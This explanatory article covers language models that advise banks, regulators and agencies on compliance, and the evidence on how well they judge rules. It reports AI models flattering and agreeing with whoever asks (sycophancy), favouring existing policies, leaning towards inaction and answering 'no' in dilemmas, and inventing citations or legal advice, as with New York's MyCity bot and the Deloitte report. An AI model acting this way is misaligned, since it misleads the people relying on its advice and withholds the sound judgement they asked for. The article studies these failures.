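# Delegating governance and compliance judgements to language model advisers

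## What a language model adviser does inside an institution

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text, first to continue a passage plausibly and then to answer questions and follow instructions. The prompt is the text that a user or another program sends to the model. Regulators, banks, insurers and government departments now ask these models questions that their own staff used to answer unaided, such as whether a company has met a rule, how large a risk is, or whether another organisation is reliable. A person normally still makes the formal decision. A model whose output informs such a decision is an adviser, and the person or institution that asks for the advice and is accountable for the decision is the principal.

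A model has no access to the principal's files unless someone supplies them. Institutions therefore often add retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in their own documents and copies them into the prompt. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary of a survey of European insurers, lists retrieval among the most common ways of combining a model with a firm's own data. The advisory layer consists of the models, the prompts, the source documents and the staff routines that stand between a question and a decision.

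### From question to decision

In an invented example, a bank buys payroll software from a supplier. The bank's security standard requires suppliers to close the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours, and once a year a compliance officer must say whether this supplier does so. The supplier has sent 900 pages of policies, audit reports and system logs.

The officer begins by typing a question, and its wording determines which records are needed to answer it. The policy document is enough to answer "Does the supplier have a 24-hour procedure?", but answering "Did the supplier close every account within 24 hours?" requires the log.

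Next, the search program splits the 900 pages into short passages, scores each for how closely it matches the question and keeps the best dozen. The model receives only these passages. The policy repeats the rule almost word for word, so it scores well. The log consists of rows of names and dates, so it may score badly.

The software then assembles the prompt from the officer's question, the text of the rule, the dozen passages and a set of standing instructions, which a colleague may have written months earlier. These instructions tell the model to answer "met", "partly met" or "not met", to give reasons and to cite pages. They may also specify what to answer when evidence is missing, and the officer might not know about this.

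The model produces a verdict with reasons. Suppose the log did reach the model, and it records 41 departures. The supplier closed 39 of the accounts within a day and the other two after a weekend. If the instructions tell the model to apply the standard strictly, it answers "partly met". If they tell it to report only material failings, it answers "met, with minor exceptions". The bank's standard has no clause on exceptions, so both answers are defensible, and whoever wrote the instructions chose between them. The model may also misapply the rule.

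The officer reads the verdict, may open the cited pages or edit a sentence, and signs. The verdict is then the bank's, and the bank files a record. A useful record includes the prompt, the retrieved passages, the model's version, its output and the officer's changes. Mitton and Smith report that insurers log prompts and outputs partly to have such an audit trail. If the bank keeps only the signed form, nobody can later tell whether the officer spent an hour on the review or ten seconds.

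### Three degrees of delegation

The bank could give the same model more or less of this job. If the model summarises, it sets out what the file contains on account closures and the officer forms a view. If it recommends, it proposes "partly met" and the officer accepts or rejects it. If it decides by default, "partly met" takes effect after, say, five working days unless someone objects. The arrangements differ in how much effort the officer must make to reach a different outcome.

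A model's recommendations can become decisions by default without anyone changing the policy. An officer who spends seven hours a day on ten files has 42 minutes for each. If the bank likes the results and sends the same officer 200 files a day, each gets about two minutes, which is too little to open a log and count dates. The officer can agree with the model in one click, but disagreeing takes a written explanation and probably a call to the supplier. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also makes agreement more likely. Under the bank's procedures the officer still decides, but in practice the model's verdict stands unless the officer notices something odd.

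The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found something similar in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on talks with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concludes that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but meaningful involvement requires a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome before it applies. The finding makes the drift credible, but does not show how common it is in banks or regulators, because the employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and hiring differs from compliance.

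Official categories can also hide the drift. US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and must flag the sensitive ones, which then need extra safeguards. In 2024 the flag covered uses that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The current test covers only uses that serve as "the principal basis" for them, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An adviser whose proposals an official signs can easily influence outcomes without being their principal basis on paper. The practical effect looks modest so far. Of the flagged 2024 uses that Brookings could match to the later inventory, 85% kept a flag. But 32 lost it, including a tool that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

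### Payoff, reciprocity and trust

The supplier's file is about past events, but many of the questions institutions ask advisers are about what another party will do. The right answers to those questions depend partly on what the institution itself does.

Suppose that two firms, A and B, both suffer security incidents and must each decide whether to tell the other about them. A payoff is what a party gains or loses from an outcome, given its own choice and the choices of others. Say that receiving a warning is worth 5, because the firm can close the same hole, and that giving one costs 2 in lawyers' time and the risk of a leak. In each round the payoffs are then:

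| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If the firms deal with each other only once, A is better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both stay silent and get 0 instead of the 3 they could have had.

Reciprocity can change this. It means treating others according to how they have behaved towards oneself (direct reciprocity) or towards third parties (indirect reciprocity). Suppose B starts by sharing and continues only as long as A shares, and each round has an even chance of being followed by another, which makes two rounds on average. A then gets an expected total of 6 by always sharing, but only 5 by staying silent, all of it in the first round.

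But A does not know whether B is such a firm or one that takes warnings and never gives any. If A shares a warning first, it is trusting B, because it accepts a possible loss in the expectation that B will act well. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B reciprocates. If B does not, A loses 2 and then stops sharing. Sharing is worth 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to A and silence is worth 5*p*, so sharing is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

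Advice can affect each step of this reasoning. If the adviser's report on B's record lowers A's estimate of *p* from 75% to 60%, A stays silent instead of sharing. An error about payoffs can do more damage. If the adviser puts the cost of a warning at 3 instead of 2, two rounds of mutual sharing bring A only 4, which is less than the 5 from silence, so sharing isn't worthwhile however much A trusts B. The adviser may also have to judge whether B's silence towards a third firm should count against B when that firm had leaked an earlier warning. The answer depends on a reputation rule, which determines whether an act makes the actor's standing good or bad.

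Firm B may also have an adviser. If firm A withholds a warning because its adviser gave it a mistaken estimate, B sees only the silence, and B's adviser can correctly report that A withheld a warning. The mistaken estimate has then led to an accurate record in B's file of what A did, although a person made every decision in each firm.

### How common such advice is in 2026

Few published figures cover only language models that give compliance or risk advice. Most count AI of every kind, or language models used for any purpose, so they are a better guide to the wider use of AI than to how common this practice is.

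The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is the broadest survey of regulators, covering 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of these, 48% were still exploring AI or hardly using it, 33% were running pilots, and about 20% had gone further. The most common task was market surveillance and misconduct detection, for which 31% of authorities were piloting or fully using AI, followed by anti-money-laundering supervision at 27%. Only 15% used it in checks on whether the people behind a firm are fit to run it. The Centre suggests that licensing work lags because the criteria are largely qualitative and a refusal needs a clear explanation. These figures include older statistical methods, but language models are probably a large part of the total, since 65% of the authorities had internal workflows built on outside companies'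 foundation models, a category of general-purpose models that includes language models.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the official totals as 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings has nearly the same number for 2025 but a rise of only 69%, which implies a 2024 base of roughly 2,100. The growth rate is therefore uncertain. It is also affected by a large jump at one agency, NASA, which FedScoop notes reported 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%. The inventory also misses much everyday advice. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, so an official who pastes a file into a general chat assistant may leave no separate entry. But the total also overstates how much AI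 is in use, because about half of the 3,611 uses had not yet reached even a pilot.

Most named deployments are closer to summarising than to recommending. The Bank of England uses language models to extract and query data for its supervisors, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The UK government's Consult tool, which Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes as running on an OpenAI model, sorts responses to public consultations. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may go further. In a draft speech for 22 October, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, described AI agents that would review cases, bring together firms' returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. Flagging what is missing from a case is already close to recommending. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for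 Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) notes that the draft has no timetable and leaves judgements about market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system to human specialists.

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal work such as data extraction and drafting made up 64% of the uses. The EU's banking authority, EBA (2025), reports that 55% of the banks it surveyed use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but this is little evidence of how their compliance departments use AI. British figures are out of date. The Bank of England and the FCA ran a new survey of firms until 31 July 2026 and, according to Burges Salmon (2026), expect to publish the results by the end of the year.

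Software vendors and recruiters also survey compliance departments, but their numbers deserve little weight because these firms sell to the market they measure. Trade press reports can at most show the direction of a trend. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance spend on AI rising, but fears about accuracy, reliability remain*, describes organisations that are spending more on AI for compliance and due diligence, though many of them doubt its output.

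### The case for using advisers

Workload is the most concrete argument for using AI in this work. The FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and expects to take on anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that staff alone cannot cover the increase and that the FCA will need software to read filings and rank risks. The change needs legislation, and EconoTimes reports a phased transition from late 2028 to 2030, so the pressure is less sudden than the PYMNTS article suggests, but the increase is still large enough to support its argument. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the chief data officer, Basia Sall, credits AI with shortening licensing reviews. The reduction is a matter of months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing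 review times, official says*. This is the agency's own account, and it does not address the quality of the reviews.

An adviser can also apply the same instructions to every file. Twelve officers judging whether a supplier acted "promptly" may each apply a different standard, so a supplier's result can depend on which officer reviews its file. Using a single model with a single prompt removes much of that variation, but it also repeats any mistake in the prompt across every supplier, whereas twelve officers would make different mistakes.

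A language model adviser can also supply expertise that an institution lacks. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes a procedure that compares the prospectuses of certain bank bonds with the capital rules those bonds must satisfy. The bonds are meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble, and small differences in wording can decide whether they do. The procedure ranks possible divergences for a supervisor to consider. On anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, it found differences that later mattered in disputes over who bore the losses. The trouble in both cases had already come to light, so this is weaker evidence than finding a divergence in a prospectus that nobody has yet disputed. Still, few small authorities employ anyone who could do this comparison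 by hand.

Those authorities perhaps have the most to gain from an adviser, and are also the least likely to have a specialist who would notice its errors. They have also used AI the least so far. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 31% of regulators in advanced economies were scaling up AI, compared with 9% in emerging and developing ones. The 11 small US agencies in the 2025 inventory together contributed 60 uses, about 2% of the total. World Bank staff, writing in the Cambridge report, find that employees of authorities in poorer countries already use generative AI widely for drafting and summaries. The few authorities there that were trying it on harder work, such as assessing risk and compliance in supervisory documents, had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

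## How well models judge whether a rule has been met

A compliance judgement takes five steps. The assessor finds the rule that applies, establishes the facts, applies the rule to them, checks whether an exception changes the result and states how certain the answer is.

In the payroll example, a model could fail at any of these. It might use last year's security standard, which allowed 48 hours. It might rely on the supplier's policy because the prompt didn't include the log. Even with the log, it might count a Monday closure as on time for an employee who left on Friday. It might overlook an exception, such as one for former employees who stay on as contractors. It might answer "met" without mentioning that the log has no entries after October.

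Small error rates add up over the five steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors at different steps are unrelated, it gets all five right in only 77% of cases (0.95 to the fifth power). The share of correct verdicts would be somewhat higher, because some errors don't affect the verdict. Most published tests cover only one or two steps, so they make a model look better than it would be at the whole job.

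### Finding the rule

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI systems 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Three of the eight systems tested were off-the-shelf products, and the other five were specialist assistants, four from companies and one from a university. A separate model graded the answers against a checklist for each question, and software compared the provisions cited in the answers with the expected ones.

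Most systems found the right part of the Act but were less reliable about the exact paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99% of the expected Articles and annexes, but only 90% when the paragraph also had to match. For the weakest off-the-shelf system, the figures were 83% and 54%. The paragraph can decide a case because Article 6(2) makes a listed set of uses high-risk and Article 6(3) exempts some of them.

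Only two of the five specialist products beat all three off-the-shelf systems overall, and their advantage came mostly from shorter answers and fewer unnecessary citations. All three authors are affiliated with regenold, the consultancy that ran the competition. It approached about 50 organisations and five took part, so the results may overstate how well specialist products perform as a group.

The rule can also change. The benchmark tests systems on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but amendments with new deadlines took effect on 27 July, while the competition was still running. In principle, a system that looked up the amended text could have lost marks for using it.

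Rules are harder to find when they are spread over thousands of court decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed them as free of such errors. General-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Those studies tested older models, but newer ones have not steadily improved. The paper also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the current rate could be quite different.

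### Establishing the facts

Researchers have tested this step least, partly because real compliance files are confidential. The closest evidence comes from a different task, advising legislators in Romania, which Lucau and Voicu (2026) studied in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* They gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed laws and asked for the official reasons behind each one. Each model answered five times per proposal, producing 450 texts. Another model then scored each text from 1 to 5 against the government's or legislators' explanatory memorandum.

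The three best models averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness to the official text, and the other three averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was among the best overall but scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments and only 4.09 for getting facts right. It tended to give the right kinds of reasons but support them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. All the models did better on laws that implement EU directives, which follow a familiar template, than on unusual proposals, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution.

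An adviser that invents a date when it reconstructs a memorandum might not do so when given the memorandum, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform for a bank that supplies the full file. They do show that a fluent, correctly structured text can contain factual errors that only a reader who knows the subject would notice.

A second model used as a checker may also miss factual errors. Lucau and Voicu conclude that their checking model captured the structure of the texts but missed factual precision. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. The checker never gave a score below 3 and tended to give longer texts higher scores, but it did detect Haiku's weakness on facts. Nobody counted how many individual errors it missed.

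A model may read a file accurately and still not establish the facts, because the party under review often wrote the file. A supplier that knows a model will read its documents can repeat the wording of the standard in every section. An officer who doubts the result can phone the supplier or ask for a demonstration, but a model limited to the documents cannot.

### Applying the rule to the facts

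*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) isolates this step by giving the model both the rule and the facts. The researchers used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring or exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five Articles of the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training then scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three scoring each excerpt.

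The researchers gave the same task to ten models, most of them from 2025, and compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.863 and was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624 and scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Instructing another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores worse on every other measure.

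These are good results for the application step, but the experts' scores are an uncertain standard. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.651 on a similar scale), and much of the disagreement came from two unusually strict or lenient assessors. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5, and nobody could say which score was right because no court had yet interpreted the Act. Even a one-point difference can matter in practice, because it may determine whether a bank approves a file or investigates it.

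A Polish study found that models performed much worse when they had to reason through a whole case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. Judges who read the answers found "cardinal errors" in professional-sounding prose. The models reliably summarised the background and spotted missing formal requirements.

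The two studies differ in language, models and scoring, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference in task probably explains part of the gap. *AIReg-Bench* gives a model one Article and an excerpt of documentation, often with a deliberate flaw, and asks for a score. A member of the Polish chamber has to work out which issues matter and write a judgment that resolves them. A bank that asks a model to compare one control with one clause is setting a task closer to *AIReg-Bench*, while a regulator that asks whether a firm's conduct as a whole was lawful is setting one closer to the chamber's work.

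### Exceptions and certainty

The systems that Virgolin and colleagues tested made many of their repeated mistakes on exceptions and conditions. One question asked whether a company planning a new use for a high-risk system still had to keep logs, given that its lawyers had concluded the new use fell outside the high-risk categories. The expected answer was no, but the grading model marked answers wrong on this point in 39 of 48 gradings (eight systems, each tested in two conditions and graded three times), typically because they applied the high-risk duty to a use it did not cover. On another question, the model marked answers wrong in 36 of 48 gradings for not giving the full conditions under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market.

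The systems gave an incomplete or wrong answer 31% of the time on questions that the benchmark's writers considered hard, compared with 17% on easy ones. The hard questions also had about twice as many points on their checklists, and once the researchers allowed for this, difficulty made no significant difference. The systems may have failed more often on hard questions because there were more points to get right, much as errors build up over the five steps of a judgement.

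The most frequent failure in the results came from a question about whether a system that merely structures or deduplicates information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no", but nearly all the systems gave answers such as "not necessarily", and the grader failed them 45 times out of 48. The paper acknowledges that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference. "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because the Act still treats a system in the listed areas as high-risk if it profiles people. An institution that penalises such hedging in its own tests could choose an adviser that overstates how certain the law is.

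In the second condition, the researchers tested whether systems stood by their answers after a simulated user said the answers might contain invented material and invited them to reconsider. The best system's overall score barely changed, and one weak system improved by five percentage points. This is reassuring about stability under mild pressure, but it does not show whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To test that, someone would have to collect a few hundred verdicts that a model labelled "90% certain" and count how many were correct. Neither this benchmark nor *AIReg-Bench* reports such a comparison.

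### Failures in public use

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that the bot was giving illegal advice. According to its answers, landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three, with narrow exceptions. The bot had failed at the first step or the third, and users could not easily spot the errors because they were asking about rules they did not know. The city added warnings and kept the service online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

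A report by the consultancy Deloitte for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, including whether the system followed the law behind it. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book that did not exist. Deloitte published a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a model from OpenAI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

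The recommendations may well have been sound. But a reader could not have confirmed that from the references, and both Deloitte and the department had let the report through. Rudge caught the error because of specialist knowledge that few reviewers of such a report would have. Similar cases still reach the courts. In October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a legal database, without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

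### Why open-ended judgement lags behind

A compliance officer can check a log to see whether a rule such as "close accounts within 24 hours" has been met. If a rule requires "appropriate" security measures, the officer has to judge how good a plan is, and there may be no later event that shows whether the judgement was right.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this kind of judgement in another field, AI safety research. They showed models pairs of research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The answers came from ten researchers, who scored 135 model-written proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference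 an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model's result was consistent with guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is slim.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they tested this on only 18 pairs. A compliance adviser with the same bias might prefer a supplier's tidy answer to the bank's questionnaire over an untidy one that describes a better control.

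The human standard is weak too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. They also worked quickly, spending about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A low score therefore shows that a model predicts these researchers' opinions badly, but not that the proposals it prefers would lead to worse research.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, and the best system now outperforms the experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce faults such as deception in other models and measured success with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours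 each.

Feedback is a more likely explanation than a simple lack of judgement, since choosing an experiment takes judgement too. The agents in the second study could train a model, measure the result and drop whatever had failed. Developers can use the same kind of automatic score to train the next model. Someone who judges a proposal or a security plan gets no such score, and if experts agree only slightly more often than chance, their opinions give developers little to train on. Baig and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they added examples of researchers' preferences to the prompt. The models often picked up crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

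Other evidence from November 2026 fits this explanation. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models' political science studies were better designed than a leading scholar's published work, but that the models mostly failed to choose better questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Both tests are narrow, since the first compares models with only one scholar and the second uses only one employer's tasks.

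In *AIReg-Bench*, the best models still matched the experts closely, even though the AI Act's requirements on risk management and oversight are fairly open-ended. But the excerpts were easier to judge than many real plans would be, since most were written to contain a particular breach of a particular Article. Compliance work probably lies between the two extremes. A model is likely to judge more reliably whether a plan contains the required elements than whether the plan is any good.

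### What a good error rate means for reviewers

Institutions often use models to screen many files and send the suspicious ones to staff. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 files, 2% of which contain a breach. The model catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Sound** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
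| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Staff receive 670 flags, of which only 180 (27%) are real breaches. The model wrongly flags only one sound file in twenty, but there are 49 times as many sound files as breaches, so most flags are false alarms. If *b* is the share of files in breach, *c* the share of breaches that the model catches and *f* the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

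The screening is still useful. If each review takes half an hour, staff spend 335 hours on the flags instead of 5,000 on all the files, and they find 90% of the breaches. But they spend 245 of those hours on compliant files, and a reviewer who has dismissed several false alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next flag. If staff wrongly dismiss one in ten of the flagged breaches, they find 162 and the number missed rises from 20 to 38.

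Staff can find the 20 breaches the model missed only if they also open some of the files it passed. Roughly one in 467 of those files contains a breach, so a random check of 200 would find none about 65% of the time. A check that finds no breaches is therefore weak evidence that the model misses nothing.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide. The model in this example judges 94.9% of the files correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 98% correctly and catch no breaches. Benchmark results can also mislead. On a test set like *AIReg-Bench*, if two-thirds of the 120 files were in breach, the same model would flag 72 breaches and 2 sound files, so 97% of its flags would be correct. An institution that expected the same rate on its own files, where 2% are in breach, would plan for far too few false alarms.

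Reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching the last few breaches. If the model caught all 200 breaches but still wrongly flagged 5% of sound files, only 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 180 but wrongly flagged only 1% of sound files, staff would review 278 flags, and 65% would be correct. An institution can try to reduce false alarms by telling the model to flag only clear breaches, but the model will then usually miss more of the doubtful ones.

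## Which way the advice leans

Two models with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. One might wrongly pass about as many files as it wrongly flags, while the other passes nearly every doubtful file. The second model has an advice bias, a systematic lean that the facts of the case do not justify. Researchers usually measure this bias by changing one detail that should not affect the advice, such as the user's opinion or which option is already in place, and counting how often the advice changes.

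### Agreeing with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person who asks. In the payroll example, one officer might tell the model that the supplier's two late closures look immaterial, and another might say they are worrying. A sycophantic adviser would tell the first officer "met, with minor exceptions" and the second "partly met", though the log is the same.

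The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. Once a model has learned to continue text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first so that its answers score higher with the second. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score whether or not the answer is right, and the model learns to agree.

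*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models side with the user. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with 51% of the forum posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure of 49% is the average of 48, 51 and 47, which suggests that it is a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests.

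To test the effect on people, the researchers had 800 Americans in one experiment discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint with 1,604 participants, had already reported most of this. The 2026 paper added an experiment in which some participants believed a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much.

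Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Training on such ratings would reward approval, but Cheng and colleagues did not train any models, so their account of the cause is an inference.

Their experiments compare approval with disapproval and do not show whether sycophantic advice is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. Its 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, after first saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Even a chatbot instructed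 to be much more sycophantic left people no further apart than those who had no chat, and users liked it less than the ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts in the answer. The effect was weaker among people who rarely use AI, which is consistent with this explanation. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that users seldom notice sycophancy when it happens, so they may discount it imprecisely.

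In an institution, the person who reads the advice is often not the one who asked for it. An officer who tells the model that a supplier looks fine may know to discount the model's agreement, but a risk committee that reads the resulting memo without seeing the question cannot. None of these experiments tested advice passed on in this way, so the reassuring result may not apply to it.

### Favouring the policy already in place

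Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether models favor existing arrangements in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of their prompts. In the first, a political staffer is considering a rule that would stop wind turbines during bird migration and lose 1% of their emissions savings, and the chatbot advises against it. When the rule is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

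The researchers built 24 dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three kinds of user and two phrasings. They ran each dilemma at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, once presenting the plan as a new proposal and once as an existing policy. Each of the six chatbots therefore received 4,800 prompts, giving 28,800 answers in total. A separate model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

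The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. If they had weighed only the trade-off, the two figures would have been the same. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of the chatbots recommending going ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger number presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the dilemmas.

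Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. An institution therefore could not expect to avoid this lean by switching suppliers. The same project found no strong sign of the lean in advice about recipes or home heating, and only tentative evidence of it in advice about car purchases.

The cause is uncertain. Models may learn to recommend whatever is most common in their training text, and that text probably covers existing policies more than proposed ones. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended electric vehicles at a lower rate than people in the user's country were already buying them. Training text that described an older car market could explain this, but the researchers did not test it.

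For a regulator, the risk is greatest when it reviews its own rules. Suppose one authority asks whether to raise its reporting threshold from €10,000 to €15,000, and a neighbouring authority asks whether to lower its own from €15,000 to €10,000. Each could receive a well-argued case for keeping its current threshold, and neither would see the other's answer.

### Favouring inaction and the answer "no"

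In the turbine example, keeping the current policy, doing nothing and answering "no" all lead to the same advice. *CogBias* (2026) notes that Ritov and Baron separated the preference for the current state from the preference for inaction in experiments on people as early as 1992. The distinction matters because the leans give different advice in other cases. Suppose that a regulator is deciding whether to suspend a firm's licence. Models with three different leans would answer as follows:

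| Question | Favours the current state | Favours inaction | Favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we suspend the licence? | No | No | No |
| Should we leave the licence in force? | Yes | Yes | No |
| A suspension starts on Monday unless we stop it. Should we stop it? | Yes | No | No |

The answers in the first column would be the same if the model rated the firm as deserving its licence. To rule that out, the regulator would have to ask the model about an identical firm that has no licence yet.

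Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found the other two leans, towards inaction and towards answering "no". They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the 13 moral dilemmas, which covered matters such as reporting unethical practices at work, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most models also leaned towards "no", so reversing the question reversed their advice. People did not show this lean. A third study, with 491 people, repeated the result on everyday dilemmas. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, from 404 Media, illustrates the lean towards "no" with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer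 "no" both when the person asks whether to leave the call and help and when they ask whether to stay on the call.

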